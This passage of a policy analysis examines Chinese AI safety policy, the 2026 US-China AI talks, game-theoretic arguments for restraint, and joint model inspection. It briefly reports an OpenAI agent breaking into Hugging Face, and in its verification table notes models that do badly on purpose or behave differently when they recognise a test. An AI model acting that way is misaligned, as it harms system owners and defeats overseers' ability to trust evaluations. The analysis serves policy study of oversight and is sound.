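Other wording came from the top leadership. The phrases about monitoring, risk warning and emergency response from the Politburo session of April 2025 reappeared in the Five-Year Plan and in Xi's speech. TC260 then copied a passage of the speech word for word into its 2026 principle on loss of control. A sentence in a framework may therefore reflect what scientists think, or it may only repeat the leader's latest speech.

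Events explain some of the timing of policy better than scientists' arguments do. Scientists had warned for years about AI that acts on its own, but officials moved fastest after one such system, an agent called OpenClaw, spread rapidly among ordinary people in China in early 2026. Within weeks, the industry ministry's vulnerability database and the national cybersecurity emergency centre had issued warnings, and the state security ministry had published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. The guidelines on agents followed in May.

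Incidents abroad had a similar effect on the party press. A week after Xi's speech, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary on the OpenAI agent that had broken into Hugging Face. Its writer, Zhong Yan, said that a long-held fear had come true and blamed America's light regulation. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the sceptic Yann LeCun as experts, but no Chinese scientists. The break-in cannot explain the earlier frameworks or the Five-Year Plan, but it gave party writers a frightening example that also embarrassed the United States.

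The Chinese government also has industrial reasons to talk about safety. Lu argues that Chinese leaders saw the safety of advanced models as a remote concern while China's own models lagged, but now need to address it to be credible as global leaders. Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium China, sees tighter rules and a willingness to slow model releases as part of a decade-long contest over whose AI the developing world uses and who writes the rules for it.

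This explanation works well for CnAISDA, whose website exists only in English, but less well for the frameworks. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 released the 2025 edition at a domestic cybersecurity event, although it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. They conclude that the edition's main audience was Chinese officials, standards bodies and developers.

Concern about stability is the hardest cause to separate from the scientists' influence. Sheehan and Singer note that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. A party that wants to control society could therefore accept the scientists' warning without sharing their values. Concern about stability alone would probably have led officials to worry about rumours, fraud and unemployment, as they do in the Five-Year Plan, but they needed researchers to tell them that a model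 might deceive its testers.

Most likely, scientists described the danger, while events and the state's own interests determined when officials adopted that description. Scientists have influenced what officials warn about much more than what officials require of companies.

### Ministries with other priorities

Sceptics think even this gives the scientists too much credit. SCSP argues that the ministries that favour control or speed have far more authority. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that the government had become more cautious about new rules and that many academic debates seemed to have little effect on policy.

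There is good evidence that scientists' warnings have had limited influence on Chinese policy. China's binding AI rules have mainly concerned politically sensitive content, and CAICT gave loss of control only a medium-to-low priority, as AI Safety in China reported. Diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation at the 2024 talks on AI between China and the United States in Geneva, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. The two Chinese members of the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, have worked mainly on applications and industry, although Wang has signed an international declaration calling for cooperation on safety risks.

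China also has no agency whose main task is to test frontier models for loss of control and stop the ones that fail. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, support from national leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The paper is discussing talks between the two governments, but its argument applies equally to policy within China, because even if Xi says that AI must remain under human control, someone still has to decide which test results would show that it no longer is.

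The scientists' supporters can reply that the scientists do not need to outrank the ministries if the ministries adopt their ideas, and to some extent this has happened. The cyberspace regulator, which enforces censorship, also oversees the frameworks that warn of AI escaping human control. In March 2026, the industry minister told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people". A month earlier, CAICT had added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list.

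Non-binding guidance can become binding later. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a plan for the standards needed to put it into practice. By October, standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulations much faster than the United States does with similar guidance.

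But labels were an easy case, because they help the government trace rumours and fraud and cost companies little. A limit on models' capabilities would cost companies far more, and the industry ministry and the NDRC would have reason to resist it. TC260 left long-term risks out of its draft national standard in 2024, which is a discouraging precedent.

Zhou Bowen now has a chance to give scientists' warnings more influence on policy, as chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also wanted countries to explore ways of recognising each other's test results. But he needs the support of vice-chairs whose institutions, such as the national cybersecurity emergency centre, deal mostly with more familiar threats.

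TC260's six priorities for 2026, published four days after that meeting, include agent safety, model guardrails, data protection and AI companions. None is specifically about loss of control. In May, TC260 discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 representatives from over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

One of those standards, perhaps one on agents, could include a test of whether a system obeys an order to stop. If the CAC checked the result before allowing a launch, as it already does for political content, a company could not release an agent that failed. This requirement would give the scientists' warning more force than all the speeches and frameworks so far, but it would apply only to products offered to the public, so a company could still run the same agent in its own laboratory.

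## Whether shared norms could restrain both countries

China would find it easier to ban the release of agents that ignore an order to stop if American developers faced a similar rule. Each government needs some reason to think that its own caution won't let the other pull ahead, though they don't have to trust each other completely. Outside observers disagree about whether Chinese statements give Americans such a reason.

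### Hopeful and sceptical readings of China

MIRI makes the most hopeful case, citing officials as well as scientists to argue that China has signalled its willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Two months later, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI as soon as possible.

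This record is long, and all of it predates the quarrel over Amodei's essay, so Chinese leaders did not start talking about AI risk to win that argument. But most of these statements call for talks or rules under the United Nations, and none of the officials offered to stop or delay a Chinese system. The nuclear agreement comes closest to restraint, although both leaders probably gave up little, since neither is likely to have wanted a machine in charge of his arsenal. The 2017 national AI plan, MIRI's earliest evidence, is mixed evidence because it also set the goal of leading the world in AI.

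After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Fudan University (2026) similarly described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising.

Sceptics think rivalry will defeat these good intentions. On 21 September 2026, days before Xi visited Washington, the American think tank CEPA published the views of several of its fellows in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026). Kevin Allison saw "no realistic path to an AI agreement" because the two governments define risk differently and Beijing cares most about protecting the party. Elly Rostoum recalled that the two countries had agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other, and thought any force the deal once had was gone. James Lewis said China's past commitments to the United States had mostly come to nothing.

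Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe. But she told ABC News that both also value AI as a means of global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

Some American officials treat restraint itself as dangerous. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, a false Chinese promise would do more harm than no promise.

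Emily Otto, one of the CEPA fellows, disagrees with Allison. She accepts that the two countries define safety differently, but thinks either would "frantically try to stop" a self-improving AI that was following imprecise instructions toward catastrophe. She wants the United States to lead by example and forbid its laboratories from fully automating AI research. Her argument answers Allison's quite well for this one danger, since a party that wants above all to stay in power would not want an AI it can't control. The argument is weaker for dangers that would mainly hurt the other country.

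### The talks of 2026

Allison had expected "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" at best, and the two governments agreed on roughly that. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November.

| Meeting | What came out of it | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue on AI and, reportedly, shared guardrails for advanced models | What the guardrails would cover |
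| Washington, September | A formal dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and what happens next |
| Shenzhen, November | Support for "minimum guardrails" and for human involvement in major military decisions | What "minimum" means, and how either side could check |

MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported in May that the two countries had agreed on shared guardrails. The Next Web found no on-the-record description of the guardrails, and no schedule, working group or signed text. A week later, Concordia AI said that the US-China dialogue had been launched and that Chinese experts were "cautiously optimistic". The leaders also set up a Board of Trade, but the American think tank CFR said it seems to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room". Officials could therefore make progress on soybeans without addressing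 the dispute over AI and chips, which affects AI developers most.

On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Four days later, Trump said that AI would be a big topic at the summit, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

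The two governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference is that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". The White House's name could cause confusion, because Andrew Yao and the others who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence used the word to mean a kind of system that nobody had yet built.

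A working channel would be useful if, for example, an agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. A quick warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack, and would help the hospital's engineers contain the agent. But the laboratory would have to tell its own government promptly, which companies may be reluctant to do. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

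The channel also asks nobody to give anything up. A developer can report an escaped agent and go on training its successor.

The most promising part of the talks may be the discussion of how to test AI models. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If officials compare their tests, they could at least find out whether they are measuring the same dangers.

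In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he also said that day that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi has not rejected a slowdown as bluntly as Trump has, but he has not proposed one either. When Amodei called for one, China's foreign ministry accused him of fear-mongering.

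Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips again, extending them to chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new controls would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Before the September summit, Dylan Welch argued in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* that "low expectations should not mean no expectations", because the two countries will need working channels when the risks become harder to ignore. This is a fair defence of the talks, but on this argument they are at most preparation for restraint.

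### When trust is enough

Whether statements and talks could lead to restraint depends on what each country expects to gain by racing. In a simple game, each country chooses either to restrain its AI development or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the country making the choice.

| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
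|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both show restraint, because they avoid a disaster and still get most of the benefits of AI. A country that races while the other holds back gets ahead, but it runs a higher risk of an accident that would hurt it too. The country that holds back alone does worst, since it falls behind and is still exposed to the other's accidents.

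The better choice depends on the probability *p* that the other country will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. If *p* is 50 per cent, racing is worth 2.5 and restraint 2, while at 80 per cent racing is worth 2.8 and restraint 3.2. The two are equal when 4*p* = 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above two thirds.

In this game, each country can choose restraint without becoming more generous, as long as it is confident enough that the other will do the same. Credible statements can raise that confidence. If American officials put the chance of Chinese restraint at 60 per cent and a convincing Chinese commitment raises their estimate to 70, their best choice changes from racing to restraint. Chinese officials have to become as confident about the United States, which is hard while an American president promises to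 win.

Some statements should not change the estimate, however. A country that secretly plans to race still has a reason to promise restraint, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other country shows restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this problem in 1990 for games of this kind. A promise is more informative if it requires a sacrifice or if others can check it, so Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is better evidence of restraint than its chief executive's signature on an open letter.

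Now suppose the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is higher than 4*p* at every probability. Even a country certain that the other will show restraint gets 5 by racing and only 4 by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More trust can't make restraint the better choice here, so the payoffs have to change.

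Repetition can change the incentives to break an agreement. Developers release new models every few months, so a country that breaks an agreement once can expect the other to stop cooperating. It gets 5 points in the first round and 2 in the second, for a total of 7, while it would get 8 from two rounds of mutual restraint. Repetition encourages restraint only while both countries expect further rounds. A country that believes the next system will decide the contest for good has no future cooperation to lose by breaking the agreement.

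Whether the payoff for racing alone is 3 or 5 depends partly on what leaders believe. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies 5. Otto's argument implies 3 or less, because a country that loses control of its own AI has won nothing. Scientists can therefore encourage restraint by making each side more confident that the other will hold back, and by persuading leaders that winning the race is worth less than it seems. The second may be more important. If Yao showed convincingly that developers cannot yet control self-improving systems, building one first would look less attractive to Beijing, whatever Washington did.

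### How much trust each kind of norm needs

The five strengths of norm put developers in very different positions:

| Norm | What a country risks by acting alone | How much trust it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a risk | Almost nothing | None |
| Promising to test | Some money and time | None, since tests also reveal faults that customers dislike |
| Setting a threshold | Little until a model crosses it | Some |
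| Delaying or withholding a release | Customers and prestige | Probably the game with 3 for short delays, and closer to 5 for long ones |
| Not building a system | Possibly a permanent lead | The game with 5, unless leaders think they could not control the system |

Norms of the first two kinds have spread easily in both countries, perhaps because developers lose little by adopting them even if their rivals do not. Their spread is therefore weak evidence that developers will adopt the stronger norms.

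Short delays are the most promising case for trust, because both governments want to keep powerful hacking models from criminals, and a developer can keep improving its model while it waits a few weeks. In the game, the legal compact proposed in London would raise *p* for every developer it bound.

A company may also have different incentives from its country. Moonshot could lose many of its customers during a two-month delay, even if China as a whole lost very little. The Chinese government can solve this by requiring every domestic developer to wait and punishing those that don't, but no authority can do the same to China and the United States.

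Whether the strongest norm could restrain both countries depends mainly on whether their leaders believe they could control superintelligence. Leaders who expect to control it will think they can't leave it to a rival, and statements by the rival's scientists are unlikely to reassure them enough. Leaders who expect to lose control of it have a reason to stop even if they distrust their rival, though they may still fear that the rival will be reckless.

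### Proof instead of promises

Inspection can help where trust is missing. In August 2026 Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University, argued that governments are wrong to try to rebuild trust before they cooperate. The Cold War powers cooperated without waiting for trust, using seismic monitoring, satellite images and visits to each other's sites so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions.

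Dong thinks both sides have reasons for doubt. Chinese officials think safety tests designed around closed American models serve American companies. American officials get little reassurance from an open Chinese pledge that no outsider can verify. Dong also complains that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". That charge is hard to prove, but if inspectors from both countries designed the tests together, neither government could easily use the results just to shut out a competitor.

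Inspectors can learn a good deal about a model without seeing its weights. A joint inspection might go like this:

1. The developer computes a *cryptographic fingerprint* of the weights, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. Nobody can work out the weights from the code.
2. The developer loads the model onto a machine that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection.
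3. Inspectors give the model tasks that both countries have agreed on, such as breaking into a practice network or obeying an order to stop. They see what it does, but not its weights.
4. After release, the machines that run the model keep records that nobody can change without leaving a trace. These show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.
5. Inspectors compare the fingerprint in the records with the one from the test, to make sure that customers are using the model that passed.

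Dong mentions several of these tools, including tamper-evident records and cryptographic methods that can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong acknowledges that the benchmarks and rules for such checks are far from settled.

China's open models are already easier to inspect than closed American ones. Foreign institutes can test a model such as Kimi K3 without its developer's help, whereas Chinese scientists who want to test an unreleased American model have to ask the company. To allow inspection, American developers would therefore have to open up more than most Chinese developers would, at least for models already released.

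Letting inspectors test models would also create risks. Bessent accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models, and inspectors could use the answers they collect to do the same. The two countries would have to limit the number of tasks and keep the answers inside the testing room. For hacking tests, they would need practice systems with invented flaws, so that a foreign government did not learn from the model how to break into real systems.

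Some facts would stay hidden even from well-run inspections:

| Claim to check | Possible evidence | What inspectors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack | Joint tests on practice networks | A model that does badly on purpose |
| Customers use the model that passed | Matching fingerprints | Other models that the developer runs privately |
| A developer has delayed a release | Public records and purchases by inspectors | Secret use by the developer or the military |
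| Nobody is training a more powerful system | Chip records and the power use of data centres | Training spread over undeclared sites |
| No AI is building its own successor | Training records and interviews with staff | Work that nobody recorded |

Claims about models already on sale are the easiest to check, while claims about what happens inside a laboratory are the hardest to check and to trust. Norms on laboratory work therefore need verification most, but inspectors are least able to verify them. Dong admits that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and concludes that verification must be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

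Even imperfect inspection can make restraint the better choice. In the game where racing alone is worth 5, if one country cheats and inspectors catch it early enough for the other to resume racing, both end up with 2. If inspectors have an even chance of doing so, racing alone is worth 3.5 on average, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. The average for restraining alone rises from 0 to 1. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the other country restrains exceeds two thirds, whereas without inspection racing was better whatever the other country did.

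The result depends on the value of racing alone. If that value were 20, even a country sure of the other's restraint would cheat unless inspectors had at least an eight-in-nine chance of catching it. Inspectors would also have to catch cheating in time, which may be impossible if AI systems improve themselves within weeks. Verification could plausibly support limits on releases in the next few years, but it is much further from supporting a ban on superintelligence.

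### Cold War scientists

The scientists who meet at IDAIS cite the Cold War as evidence that such cooperation can succeed. In their 2024 Beijing statement, they credited scientists and governments with helping to avert a nuclear catastrophe. Their supporters point in particular to the Pugwash conferences. Ruwitch (2026) reports in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that similar informal talks now connect American and Chinese think tanks and universities.

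The best parallel is the ban on nuclear tests. The main obstacle to a complete ban was that underground explosions can look like earthquakes on distant instruments. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference discussed placing sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", on each other's territory. Soviet leaders took up the idea, but the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but not underground.

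Scientists who lacked power thus gave governments a practical idea to negotiate over. IDAIS could do the same by designing AI tests that both countries accept. But the governments that signed the treaty limited it to what they could verify, and both exploded more bombs after it than before, nearly all underground. A limit on AI releases could likewise lead developers to keep their most capable systems inside their laboratories, where outsiders can't see them.

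The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a stronger warning against relying on shared norms. It bans an entire class of weapons but provides for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining. Scientists worked in that programme, so a shared scientific culture did not prevent the violation.

The Cold War comparison is too hopeful for AI in other ways too. Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, but a training run produces no such signal. Governments owned the bombs, while companies build most advanced AI and earn money from it. By 1963, leaders on both sides had seen what nuclear weapons do to cities and had just come close to using them in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger that Yao and Zeng Yi describe has no such example yet. Officials frightened by the escaped agents of 2026 have set up a channel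 for alerts but have so far not signed a treaty.

### The gene-edited babies

A case from China provides better evidence about Chinese scientists. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited at the embryo stage to try to make them resistant to HIV. Almost at once, more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a public condemnation, calling the experiment crazy and saying it had badly damaged the reputation of Chinese science.

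The state acted too. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect law and ethics. In March 2021 an amendment to the Criminal Law made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

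The He Jiankui case shows that Chinese scientists can condemn a colleague in public, and that a norm they defend can become criminal law in little more than two years. China's rules from 2003 already prohibited implanting gene-edited embryos, but they had done little to deter him. The government quickly fixed that weakness, which was similar to one in the AI principles of 2019. The scientists probably do not deserve all the credit, because the outrage was worldwide and the affair embarrassed the government.

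The comparison with gene editing fails mainly because the incentives differ. No ministry or large company expected to profit from gene-edited babies, and China did not fear that American clinics would produce them first. Going ahead alone brought disgrace instead of an advantage, so China gave up almost nothing by banning the practice and did not need an American promise in return. AI, by contrast, is a national priority, and many of the scientists who would have to condemn a dangerous project depend on the state that supports it.

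He Jiankui's offence was also easy to recognise. Everyone could agree that editing an embryo and implanting it broke the norm, while experts might argue for months about whether a model had improved itself without help. The law came after the children had been born. A late law can still prevent the next case of gene editing, but a law passed after people had lost control of a powerful AI might have no effect.

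The closest equivalent in AI to the He Jiankui case would be a small company that released a dangerous model and caused a scandal abroad. Chinese scientists would probably condemn the company, and the government would have good reason to punish it. It is much harder to predict from his case how they would treat a leading Chinese laboratory that broke the same norm while overtaking the Americans.
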